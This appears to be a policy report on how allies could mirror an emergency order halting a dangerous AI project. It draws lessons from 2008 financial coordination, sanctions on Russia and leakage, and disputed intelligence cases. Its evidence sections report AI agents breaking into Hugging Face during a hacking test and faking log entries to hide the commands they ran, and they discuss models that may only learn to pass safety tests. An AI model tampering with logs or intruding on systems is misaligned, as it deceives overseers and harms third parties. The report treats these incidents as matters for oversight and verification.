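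Under a swap line, the Federal Reserve gives a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for the same value of that bank's currency, and the two later reverse the exchange at the original rate. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its commercial banks and bears the loss if they fail to repay. This arrangement resembles a matching order because the Federal Reserve does not have to supervise or sue the foreign commercial banks.

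By 29 September 2008, nine central banks had swap lines with the Federal Reserve worth $620 billion in total, according to its *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008). The committee, which sets American interest rates, had approved the latest increase in a conference call.

The central banks then arranged a joint cut in interest rates. Lanman (2008), a Bloomberg reporter, reconstructed the calls between Ben Bernanke of the Federal Reserve, Jean-Claude Trichet of the ECB and Mervyn King of the Bank of England.

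| New York time | Step |
|---|---|
| Saturday 4 to Monday 6 October | Bernanke, Trichet and King discuss a joint cut by telephone and come to favour it |
| Tuesday 7 October, 06:00 | The heads of the Japanese and Canadian central banks join them to edit a statement drafted in Washington |
| Tuesday, 17:30 | The Federal Reserve's committee meets by video and votes unanimously for a half-point cut |
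| Wednesday 8 October, 07:00 | The central banks publish the joint statement |

The central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland cut their rates. Japan, whose rate was already only 0.5 per cent, declared its "strong support" without cutting. China cut by 0.27 points the same day but did not sign the statement.

The ECB had been the hardest to persuade. It had raised rates in July over worries about inflation, and Trichet did not signal a change until 2 October. The Star Tribune's *Bernanke's statements on Oct. 7, 2008 are really pretty remarkable* (2014) prints part of the transcript of the Federal Reserve committee's meeting. Bernanke told his colleagues that a joint cut would make it easier for the ECB to change course. He also said that he might not have proposed a cut that day without the chance to act jointly, and that the Federal Reserve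 could worry less about a falling dollar if other countries cut too. An agreed AI halt could reassure allies in the same way, since no government would lose computing work to a neighbour that kept its sites open.

American share prices fell again on the day of the cut. On Saturday 11 October the Federal Reserve's committee voted to remove the limits on its swap lines with the ECB and the British, Swiss and Japanese central banks. The European changes became public on Monday 13 October and the Japanese change a day later. Commercial banks in those countries could then borrow as many dollars as they wanted, at a fixed interest rate, if they provided enough security. By December, foreign central banks owed more than $580 billion under the swap lines.

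### Why central banks could act together

Central bank governors know each other well. They meet every two months in Basel, and their staff talk far more often. Laurence Meyer, a former Federal Reserve governor, told Bloomberg that the joint rate cut was easier than it looked because of "such continuous communication". Trichet already knew what Bernanke's committee did and who could speak for it.

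The central banks also had almost identical tools. Each could cut a short-term interest rate by the same amount at the same minute, and one page of text could describe the whole action. Laws written years earlier let them do this without asking a minister or parliament. The ECB's council decided by teleconference.

The evidence was also public. Anyone could see without American intelligence reports that share prices had collapsed and banks had stopped lending to each other. Policymakers still disagreed for months about what the evidence meant, and the ECB acted only after European banks such as Fortis had begun to need rescues.

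The United States chose its partners partly out of self-interest, because a European bank short of dollars might have sold American assets quickly and pushed their prices down further. On 29 October the Federal Reserve added swap lines of up to $30 billion each for Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore, which it considered large and systemically important economies. It kept the right to approve each withdrawal by these four.

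### Ireland's guarantee

Finance ministers coordinated much less well in the same weeks. On 30 September, after an overnight meeting about its failing banks, the Irish government guaranteed the deposits and most of the debts of six banks for two years. The guarantee covered about €440 billion, more than twice Ireland's annual economic output. Ireland had not agreed the guarantee with its European partners.

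Savers in Britain began moving money to Irish banks, because no British bank could offer the same protection. Within a week the governments of Greece, Denmark and Germany had promised to protect deposits too. Chancellor Angela Merkel made the German promise on 5 October, the day after she agreed with the French, British and Italian leaders in Paris to cooperate. Two days later, Bernanke complained to his committee of a "remarkable lack of coordination in the European Union" on such measures.

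Irish ministers had a reason not to wait, because they believed their largest banks might not be able to open that morning. But their guarantee moved part of the risk to other countries, whereas a cut in Irish interest rates would not have. Ministers were also committing taxpayers' money and had to answer for it to their own parliaments. The euro-area governments agreed a common approach to guaranteeing banks on 12 October, twelve days after Ireland acted.

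### Britain's freezing order against Landsbanki

About 300,000 British savers had deposited more than £4 billion in Icesave, the online accounts of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki. Iceland's regulator took over the bank on 7 October. The Icelandic government promised to protect deposits in Iceland, but British ministers did not believe it would pay savers abroad.

The Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain at 10:10 the next morning, less than two hours before the Bank of England announced its part in the joint rate cut. It used the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which lets ministers freeze assets when they reasonably believe that a foreign government or resident is likely to harm the British economy. The act does not require any link to terrorism, but Icelanders were furious to find their bank on the Treasury's list of financial sanctions, next to al-Qaeda. Tens of thousands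 signed a petition saying they were not terrorists.

The order stopped money from leaving Britain, and the Treasury paid the savers itself. It lifted the freeze in June 2009. The dispute over who should bear the cost lasted until 2013, when the EFTA Court ruled that Iceland had not broken European law. Britain and Iceland were NATO allies but had not agreed beforehand how to treat each other's customers when a bank failed. Later bank resolution law filled much of this gap, but no comparable law protects an ally's users when a government stops an AI system.

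### Short-selling bans after 2008

Regulators never again restricted short selling as widely. In May 2010 Germany alone banned naked short selling of some bank shares and of euro-area government bonds, starting at midnight on the day of the announcement. France declined to follow. In August 2011 France, Italy, Spain and Belgium announced bans on the same evening, after their regulators had consulted through the EU's markets authority, ESMA, but Britain did not join them. Spain and Italy imposed new bans in July 2012 without France and Belgium.

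In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic hit share prices worldwide, six EU countries (Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy and Spain) restricted short selling for two months, but Germany, Britain and the United States did not. The shock was at least as visible as the one in 2008, so a common shock cannot have been enough to make countries act together.

National interests explain part of the split. Spain and Italy had weak banks to protect in 2011 and 2012, while London earned money from the funds that the bans restricted. But regulators had also learned from 2008, and by October 2009 the FSA preferred disclosure rules and would accept direct restrictions only temporarily and in exceptional conditions. Some of the later disagreement was therefore a sensible response to evidence that the bans had not worked.

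The EU tried to restore coordination by law. A regulation that took effect in November 2012 let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict short selling directly if a threat crossed borders and national regulators had not dealt with it. Britain sued to have that power struck down and lost in 2014. Even in this narrow area of finance, it took a court case to get every member state to accept an authority that could overrule its own regulator.

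### What an AI emergency would have in common with 2008

If an AI system were already attacking hospitals or banks in several countries, the emergency might be visible to everyone. If engineers had instead found dangerous behaviour inside a laboratory, only the developer and the state issuing the halt order would have the evidence at first. Allies would then have less evidence than the ECB did in 2008, when it could see European banks failing.

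The other conditions are mostly missing. Staff at the AI safety institutes know each other, but most have no power to shut anything down, and the ministers and police chiefs who have that power rarely deal with AI. Governments also have different legal tools. In the invented case, the Dutch would use an emergency ordinance and the Japanese an informal request, so the two governments could not simply sign the same document. No ally has an independent AI authority that could order a halt the way a central bank changes interest rates.

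Legislators could grant some of the necessary powers before an emergency. The American short-selling ban was a mistake, but the order that imposed it is a useful model for a halt statute. The SEC could act overnight under a power Congress had already granted, but it had to decide within ten business days whether an extension was necessary, and the order could not last more than 30 days in total. If several allies passed the same short clause, giving a named official in each country the power to order a halt, those officials could agree on a common text in one call. Each would then sign an order valid in their own country.

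## Sanctions against Russia since 2022: speed and leakage

The short-selling bans spread quickly in 2008 because regulators already had the power to impose them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, allied governments matched one another's orders on a far larger scale. Within four days they had blocked roughly half of Russia's foreign reserves. Efforts to stop the flow of goods took longer and have never fully worked.

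### Three weeks in 2022

| Date | What governments did |
|---|---|
| 21 February | Russia recognises two breakaway regions of Ukraine; the US bans trade with them |
| 22 February | The US and Britain sanction several Russian banks; Germany suspends approval of the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline |
| 23 February | The EU adopts its first package; Japan and Australia announce measures |
| 24 February | Russia invades; the US restricts Russia's two largest banks and technology exports |
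| 25 February | The EU adopts a second package; the EU, Britain and the US freeze President Putin's assets |
| 26 February | Western governments promise to block Russia's central bank and remove some banks from SWIFT |
| 27 February | Japan joins the SWIFT measure |
| 28 February | The US and the EU ban dealings with the central bank; Switzerland says it will adopt the EU's sanctions |
| 2 March | The EU orders seven banks off SWIFT from 12 March |
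| 15 March | The EU adopts a fourth package; Britain gains an urgent sanctions procedure |

The European Commission, France, Germany, Italy, Britain, Canada and the United States promised on 26 February to restrict the Russian central bank's use of its reserves, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Sweeping New Sanctions*. It was a Saturday, so the bank had little chance to move its money before the legal orders followed on Monday. Russia held about $630 billion in reserves, of which around $300 billion was in the currencies of countries that joined the freeze. Most of that $300 billion was held at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments. The allies could not freeze Russia's gold, which was in Moscow, or its holdings in Chinese yuan.

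SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks, is a Belgian company and has to obey EU law. Even so, fourteen days passed between the promise to disconnect Russian banks and the disconnection. Governments first had to agree which banks to remove, and the EU then gave those banks ten days to wind down their business.

The allies moved fast partly because they left out the measures that would have hurt them most. The seven banks did not include Sberbank, Russia's largest, or Gazprombank, which handled payments for gas. The US banned dealings with Russia's central bank but issued a licence for energy transactions. An American official said the licence was meant to protect European energy markets, according to AJOT's *The sanctions imposed so far on Russia*.

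### The preparation behind the speed

American officials began discussing possible sanctions with the European Commission in November 2021, after US intelligence agencies saw Russian troops gathering. By February they had draft lists of targets and knew which measures each government would accept. Daleep Singh, an economic adviser at the White House, and Björn Seibert, who ran the office of the Commission's president, handled much of the contact.

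The exception was the central bank freeze, which officials largely settled between the Thursday of the invasion and the Saturday announcement, after governments had seen the scale of the attack. They could act this quickly because the US president already had emergency economic powers and the EU could amend a sanctions regulation it had passed in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea.

The United States also gave other governments a reason to copy its export controls. Its new rule covered many goods made abroad with American technology, but exempted countries that adopted similar controls. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, but it promised matching controls on 28 February and had its exemption by 4 March. Washington could make a similar offer to allies during a halt, for instance by exempting their data centres from limits on American chips if they agreed to mirror halt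 orders.

### Copying an ally's sanctions list

Britain was at first slower than the EU to sanction individuals. The EU froze the assets of 351 members of the lower house of Russia's parliament on 23 February 2022, but Britain did not sanction its members as a group until 11 March. British ministers had to have grounds to suspect each person, and collecting the evidence took time. The UK Parliament then passed the *Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022* in two weeks, which let ministers rely on sanctions an ally had already imposed.

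The procedure is now in section 11 of the *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018*. It works as follows:

1. The person must already be subject to a similar sanction, or one with a similar purpose, in the United States, the EU, Canada or Australia. Ministers can add other countries by regulation.
2. The minister must consider it in the public interest to use the urgent procedure.
3. The designation (the naming of a person or firm on a sanctions list) lapses after 56 days unless the minister certifies that there are reasonable grounds to suspect the person, or that the first two conditions still hold.
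4. If the minister relies on the first two conditions again, the designation lasts another 56 days. After that it survives only if the minister has reasonable grounds to suspect the person.

The minister must tell the person which foreign sanction the decision relies on, but can give the full reasons later. On 15 March, the day the Act took effect, the Foreign Secretary used it in announcing sanctions on more than 370 people and organisations. For anyone listed by the urgent route that day, ministers had until 10 May to certify the case for the first time and until 5 July to find their own grounds. In 2025 *The Sanctions (EU Exit) (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations 2025* extended the choice between standard and urgent procedures to Britain's Venezuela sanctions.

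This is the existing statute closest to automatic mirroring. The minister must still make a decision, but can act first and then has up to 112 days to build a British case. A halt statute on these lines, like a recognition statute modelled on bank resolution, would spare ministers the slowest step in issuing a matching order. Its time limit would probably need to be much shorter than 56 days, because a developer loses far more from an idle cluster than most people lose from a frozen bank account.

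Ministers might try to use the existing procedure against the developer in the invented case. An asset freeze forbids British companies to provide the target with funds or economic resources anywhere in the world, and rented computing may count as such a resource. The English cloud company might then have to stop serving the Dutch and Japanese sites. But the United States would first have to take action against the developer that a British minister could reasonably consider similar to a sanction, and American sanctions rarely target American companies. Britain would also need a sanctions regime whose purpose fits the danger. Its regime on cyber attacks might fit if the model were breaking into computers, but probably not if it were only being trained.

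### The EU's unanimity rule

EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 governments. The early packages took a day or two to agree because every government wanted to respond. Once agreed, the measures applied in all 27 countries at once, which separate matching orders could not do as neatly.

The delays grew when sanctions began to cost individual members more. The Commission proposed a ban on most Russian oil on 4 May 2022, and governments adopted it on 3 June, after Hungary won an exemption for oil arriving by pipeline.

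The EU's 20th sanctions package shows how a government can use its veto to bargain over something else. The EU had planned to adopt it in late February 2026, on the fourth anniversary of the invasion, but Hungary and Slovakia blocked it. Russian oil had stopped reaching them through the Druzhba pipeline in January, and both accused Ukraine of delaying repairs for political reasons. According to ČT24's *Slovensko a Maďarsko odvolaly blokaci balíku sankcí proti Rusku*, the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, refused to agree until the oil flowed again. The two countries dropped their objections the day after Ukraine announced that it had repaired the pipeline, and the package passed on 23 April, about two months late.

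Orbán lost power that spring, but the disagreements continued. The Commission proposed the 21st package in June, and governments agreed on it in late July. The day before they agreed, Enikos' *ΕΕ* (2026) reported that Greece, Austria and others were holding it up to protect national interests. Orlova (2026), in *Orbán Is Gone, But EU Russia Sanctions Fight Continues*, made the same point. Hungary's opposition had apparently helped hide other governments' doubts.

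EU sanctions on Russia normally expire unless all 27 governments renew them every six months, so a single country could have released the Russian central bank's money. In December 2025 the EU got around this by using an emergency clause in its treaties, which requires only a qualified majority, to keep the money frozen indefinitely. Hungary and Slovakia voted against.

A Dutch halt order would not need an EU vote, because the Netherlands would issue it under its own emergency law. A unanimous EU vote would matter if allies wanted the EU to impose one halt on every member state, or to keep a halt going for a year.

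### How goods got through

Leakage is the share of a forbidden activity that continues through countries or channels outside the measure. The best-known study of leakage from the sanctions on Russia is *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023), by economists linked to the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. It uses monthly export records for thousands of product types from January 2017 to December 2022 and examines Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. These countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks.

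The economists compared exports of sanctioned goods with exports of other goods, before and after the sanctions, and compared both with exports to the rest of the world. This removes the effect of broader changes, such as a general rise in demand in Kazakhstan. EU and British exports to Russia fell about 80 per cent more steeply for sanctioned goods than for others. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose about 30 per cent more than those of other goods. Exports of the two groups of goods had followed similar trends before March 2022, which makes it more likely that the sanctions caused the change.

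The extra exports to Russia's neighbours equalled only about 10 per cent of the fall in direct sales to Russia, but for more than 200 types of product they replaced a large part of the lost sales. New supply routes took two to four months to appear.

*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024), a later version of the study, extended the data to the end of 2023 and examined what happened to goods in transit. Lorries and trains from Europe to Kazakhstan usually cross Russia. RFE/RL's *How Central Asia Helps Russia Circumvent Sanctions* describes how a Kazakh or Kyrgyz company orders goods, the shipment leaves from a country such as Poland or Finland, and a Russian customer takes the goods on the way. The economists identified these shipments by matching export records with the destination countries' import records. About half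 of the abnormal exports to the three countries never appeared as imports there.

The 10 per cent figure is a poor measure of total leakage because it covers only goods that left the EU or Britain for three small economies. Russia also bought from China and Türkiye, which imposed no sanctions, and the study found that their exports to Russia grew from about mid-2022. Chips made in Asia for American companies may never have passed through Europe.

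In January 2024, researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics reported on about 2,800 foreign components found in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine. Roughly 95 per cent came from companies based in sanctioning countries. The researchers also used customs data to estimate Russia's imports of the goods most needed for weapons. In the first ten months of 2023, these imports were only about 10 per cent below their level before the sanctions. This is a much worse result than the European study suggests, mainly because the Kyiv estimate counts goods from every country.

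Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of export-controlled goods China sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for China's other customers. Part of the apparent recovery in Russia's imports therefore reflects higher prices. These prices are a real cost for a war economy with a limited budget, but a developer expecting billions from an AI model might pay them.

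### The oil price cap

The allies tried a different method with oil because they wanted Russia to keep selling it but earn less. From 5 December 2022 the EU stopped buying most seaborne Russian crude. The G7, the EU and Australia also barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel. Greek tankers and London insurers dominated the trade, so these services looked like a chokepoint.

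In early 2023 Russian crude sold at a discount of around $30 a barrel. Economists disagree about how much of the discount the price cap caused. A study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas attributed much of it to the EU's refusal to buy, which left Russia selling to distant Indian refiners who could bargain for lower prices. Over the following months Russia gathered a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners and insurers, and by the second half of 2023 most of its crude was selling above the cap.

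The EU responded by banning individual ships from its ports, about 640 by April 2026. In July it added another 41, including for the first time ships that supply the shadow fleet, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *21st EU Sanctions Package* (2026). It also suspended adjustments to its price cap until July 2027. The cap normally follows the market, and a war involving Iran had pushed oil prices up, so an adjustment would have let Russia earn more. Russia has stopped hiding some of the shadow fleet. In *Inside the legal design of America's Russia sanctions U-turn*, Miyares writes that tankers flying the Russian flag carried 36 per cent of the fleet's oil in September 2026.

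The price cap on Russian oil shows that a chokepoint can become less effective over time. Shipping and insurance were concentrated in a few countries for convenience, and Russia built a worse but workable alternative in about a year.

### What slowed the leaks

The EU banned the transit of goods with military uses through Russia in February 2023 and extended the ban to industrial goods in June. Missing shipments of military-use goods then fell somewhat compared with other goods. Chupilkin and colleagues think traders had also begun to fear American penalties, so the fall is hard to attribute to the transit ban alone.

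In 2023 the US, the EU, Britain and Japan agreed on a common list of high-priority goods to guide customs officers and exporters. By 2024 it had 50 product codes, with several types of integrated circuit at the top. Since March 2024 EU exporters have had to include a ban on resale to Russia in many of their contracts for these goods.

The strongest measure targeted foreign banks. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order threatening them with the loss of their dollar accounts if they handled significant transactions for Russia's arms industry. This is a secondary sanction, which penalises people in third countries for business that is legal there. China's exports of high-priority goods to Russia exceeded $600 million in December 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. By the following spring they had fallen to about $300 million a month.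 Some of that trade probably continued through smaller banks or under less obvious labels, but no other measure produced so quick a fall.

Chupilkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own data. Rerouted trade was much smaller for products whose buyers usually rely on banks to finance the purchase, since traders can hide goods more easily than payments.

The EU was slower to act against whole countries. In June 2023 it gave itself the power to ban exports of particular goods to a country that passes them to Russia. It first used this power almost three years later, on 23 April 2026, to stop sales of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan, according to Ropes & Gray's *The EU's 20th sanctions package against Russia*. Politics is a better explanation for the delay than cost, which was small at least for the biggest exporters. Brookings' *Transshipments from the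 EU to Russia* calls the extra sales to Central Asia and the Caucasus "a rounding error" for Germany and Italy. Defence24's *EU's 22nd sanctions proposal targets former soldiers, banks and sports* argues that governments would struggle to find the will to target China, India or Türkiye, which matter far more to Europe's economy.

Some routes have since reopened. According to a research report described in the Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade*, flows of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025.

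### Washington and Brussels diverge

In autumn 2026 the United States began to loosen its sanctions while the EU tightened its own. On 9 October, with fuel prices high, the Treasury licensed dealings in Russian diesel worldwide until April 2027. Earlier licences had lasted 30 days and covered only cargoes already at sea. On 15 October the Treasury extended a waiver for petrol stations owned by the Russian company Lukoil, according to The National's *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027* (2026). The next day President Trump waived tariffs of up to 100 per cent on the largest buyers of Russian energy, two days before they were due to begin. He had signed the law creating the tariffs a month earlier.

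That autumn the EU agreed to add almost 1,600 names to its sanctions list, the list's largest single extension of the war (Mediafax, *UE adoptă cea mai amplă extindere a sancțiunilor împotriva Rusiei*). In November it added 113 more, including companies in the United Arab Emirates, China and Oman that buy Russian oil products (HírTv, *Újabb szankciókat vet ki Oroszországra az Európai Unió*, 2026). On 23 November the Commission proposed cutting about 60 more Russian banks off from SWIFT. A trader in Dubai may now have an American licence to buy Russian diesel and still risk a European asset freeze for buying it.

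Matching orders can diverge in this way because each government decides when to end its own. Britain's urgent procedure partly addresses this. If the only foreign sanction supporting a designation ends in the first weeks, the minister cannot renew the designation on that basis. After those weeks, the designation rests on British evidence and can outlast the American one. Allies matching a halt order would need a similar rule. Otherwise the United States might settle with the developer and lift its order while the Dutch site stayed shut, or the Dutch might reopen their site while the Virginia one was still shut.

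### Which parts of an AI project resemble money, and which resemble goods

Allies froze Russia's reserves quickly because a few institutions held the money and could not risk disobeying. Sanctions on goods were harder to enforce because thousands of sellers could ship them by many routes. An AI project contains both types of target, some held by a few institutions and others sold by many suppliers.

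A large training run is more like the Russian money frozen at Euroclear, because it is hard to hide or move and a few orders to a few operators can stop it. But the freeze did not reach Russia's yuan and gold, which lay outside the countries that joined it, and a halt order would likewise not reach a cluster in a country that refused to issue a matching order.

AI chips leak past export controls as other goods do. They are small, valuable and easy to resell. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is more than eight times the number of chips Meta used to train its Llama 3 models, although the smuggled chips went to many buyers. This kind of smuggling hardly matters in the first few days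 of a halt, because new routes take months to set up, but it matters a great deal if the halt lasts a year and the developer has money to build again elsewhere.

A copied weights file is harder to control than sanctioned goods. It crosses borders without passing through customs, and copying it leaves the original in place. Governments could reasonably call the sanctions useful when 10 per cent of the lost trade returned through other routes, because Russia still went without the rest. That reasoning doesn't apply to weights, because one complete copy is the whole model. Officials could monitor the data centres able to run it, but far more companies could supply machines for that than could host a large training run.

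## What evidence would persuade allies that there is an emergency

Allied governments sanctioned Russia within days because nobody could deny that its army had crossed the border. But an AI emergency might begin inside a laboratory, where only the developer and the state issuing the halt order can see it. The weakest assumption in the earlier estimates for stopping the Dutch and Japanese sites is probably that both governments would quickly believe the American evidence.

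### What Washington could show

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | The model can do something dangerous, or tries to | A national AI institute with access to the model | Experts have no agreed test for loss of control |
| Incident logs | What the system did, and to whom | Victims and data centre operators | The system may have altered them |
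| Records of computing use | Where the run is and roughly how large | The operator and its electricity supplier | A dangerous run looks like a safe one |
| Internal messages | What the developer's staff knew and feared | Investigators with legal powers or the developer's consent | Staff may have disagreed or been wrong |
| The model itself | Whether others can reproduce the behaviour | The few institutes with the machines and skills | Every copy is one more to guard |

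The hardest thing to check is what a model might do later. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Developers publish results from tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the model to pass those tests.

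Logs are better evidence, though an AI system may tamper with them. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had faked entries so that the record showed a different command from the one it had run. The fakes were all small, but allies would still want a second set of logs from someone outside the developer's control. In the invented case, the Dutch and Japanese operators keep their own records of network traffic and power use, and their governments can request those records without going through Washington.

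### Proof and secrecy

The most convincing evidence is often what a developer least wants to release. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

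A summary can also sound firmer than the evidence behind it. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above two. Even people who see the private evidence may interpret it differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

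Governments can get round part of this problem by showing the evidence to a few people and publishing only those people's conclusions. Anthropic now has a similar arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see the model's architecture or customer data. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to them in public. Allied inspectors could work on similar terms, but the US government would have to clear them first. Under the deemed-export rule, a Dutch inspector might also need a licence to look at the model.

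Two other kinds of secret are harder to share. If an intelligence agency learned of the danger by intercepting messages, sharing the evidence could expose its methods. A log proving that a model had found a way into hospital computers would also show readers how to break in. Allies might have to let one trusted institute examine such material and tell the others only whether it supports the claim of an emergency.

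### Iraq, 2003

On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He played intercepted conversations and described mobile laboratories for making biological agents. The main source for the claim about the laboratories was an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence officers had warned the CIA that they could not verify his account, and had not let American officers question him freely.

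Britain, Australia and Poland sent troops. France, Germany and Canada refused to join the invasion of Iraq, and the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, said publicly that he was not convinced. President Jacques Chirac of France thought Iraq probably had banned weapons, but wanted to give UN inspectors more time.

On 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion of Iraq, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. His staff had established this within about a month of receiving copies. After the invasion, the American-led search team found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. In 2005 a US commission concluded that the country's intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. Britain's Chilcot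 inquiry found in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify.

In the case for the 2003 Iraq war, claims that outsiders could test were quickly disproved, but the informant Curveball's story lasted because the people relying on it could not question him. An ally facing a halt order should ask early who has spoken to the engineers and who has seen the raw logs.

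### Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

American officials correctly warned that Russia planned to invade Ukraine, but several allies doubted them. In November 2021 Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed NATO governments on a possible invasion. In early December officials gave the *Washington Post* an assessment, with satellite images, that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. The American and British governments then published specific warnings, including a British one about a Russian plan to install a friendly leader in Kyiv and an American one about a plan to stage a video to justify an attack. They usually withheld the evidence. When a reporter asked for proof of the video plot, the State Department's spokesman offered little beyond his own statement.

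In early 2022, Britain, Poland and the Baltic states took American warnings of a Russian invasion of Ukraine seriously. French and German officials accepted that Russian troops were at the border but doubted that President Putin would order a full invasion. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, later said French analysts had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Moscow. Memories of the faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons also made people cautious.

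Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, anyone could buy satellite pictures of its troops, but the pictures could not show what Putin had decided. A halt order raises the same difficulty. Allies may be able to confirm that a model attacked a computer, but the claim that it will do much worse next week rests on judgment. Washington could make its judgment easier to test by issuing predictions, as it did before the invasion. If it predicted that the model would try to contact a particular server, a Dutch operator could watch its own network for the attempt.

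### Huawei, 2018 to 2020

From 2018 the US government pressed its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks because the Chinese state might use its equipment to spy. Britain was unusually well placed to judge this risk because a centre in Banbury, which Huawei paid for and British officials supervised, had examined the company's products since 2010. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious flaws in Huawei's engineering, but the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

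American officials brought further material to London in January 2020, and British officials indicated that it contained little new. On 28 January the British government barred Huawei from the sensitive core of the networks but let it supply up to 35 per cent of the rest.

On 15 May Washington changed its export rules so that foreign factories using American equipment needed a licence to make chips Huawei had designed. Sixty days later Britain banned companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers said Huawei would now have to use unfamiliar components whose security Britain could not adequately check.

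The evidence of spying had hardly changed, so American pressure better explains the reversal. The pressure worked partly by creating a real technical problem that British experts could confirm. A rebellion by Conservative MPs in March had also already weakened the January decision. Washington has similar leverage over AI, since most large data centres depend on American chips. But the reversal took almost six months, which is far too long for a halt, and giving in to a threat does not show an ally whether the model is dangerous.

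### The institutes that could check

Several governments have technical staff who could examine an American claim. Britain announced the first national AI safety institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. In November 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed a network of such bodies. All the allies in the invented case are members in their own right except the Netherlands, which relies on the EU's membership.

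The network's first joint test used Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download. Institutes ran the same questions on it and found that small differences in method could change the results considerably. Later rounds used several languages to test AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. These tests would help officials interpret each other's results in a crisis, but they don't give officials access to unreleased models, and the network has no emergency procedure that obliges a member to grant it.

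A minister could use the International AI Safety Report to judge whether an alleged danger is plausible. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which draws on more than 100 experts and appeared in a second edition in February 2026. Because the experts review published research, they cannot confirm an incident that happened the same day.

Access became harder during 2026. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI before its September launch, the first time it had left the institute out, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British until American testing was complete. An ally that had never tested earlier versions would have nothing to compare with an alarming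 new one.

France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two ministerial meetings in September and October to seek a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. She told the French Senate that Washington would not join a statement with the other six members and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*. To Pontiki reports that a White House official objected to an ill-defined body and unnecessary bureaucracy. France plans to reopen the talks in December. Washington may have good reasons to dislike this design, but its refusal has delayed the arrangement that would make its own halt orders easier for allies to believe.

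### Hugging Face and AISI's own incident

The Hugging Face break-in is the best guide to how long investigators need to identify the source of an attack. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, first visited OpenAI for two days from 29 July. They found gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days on site in all. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was too much to read, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, when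 it was the name of an agent that organised others.

METR published its account on 26 August, 44 days after the attack. OpenAI had set the dates METR could examine and could redact non-public information, but METR judged that its account described any important omissions. OpenAI also published an account, which METR did not check.

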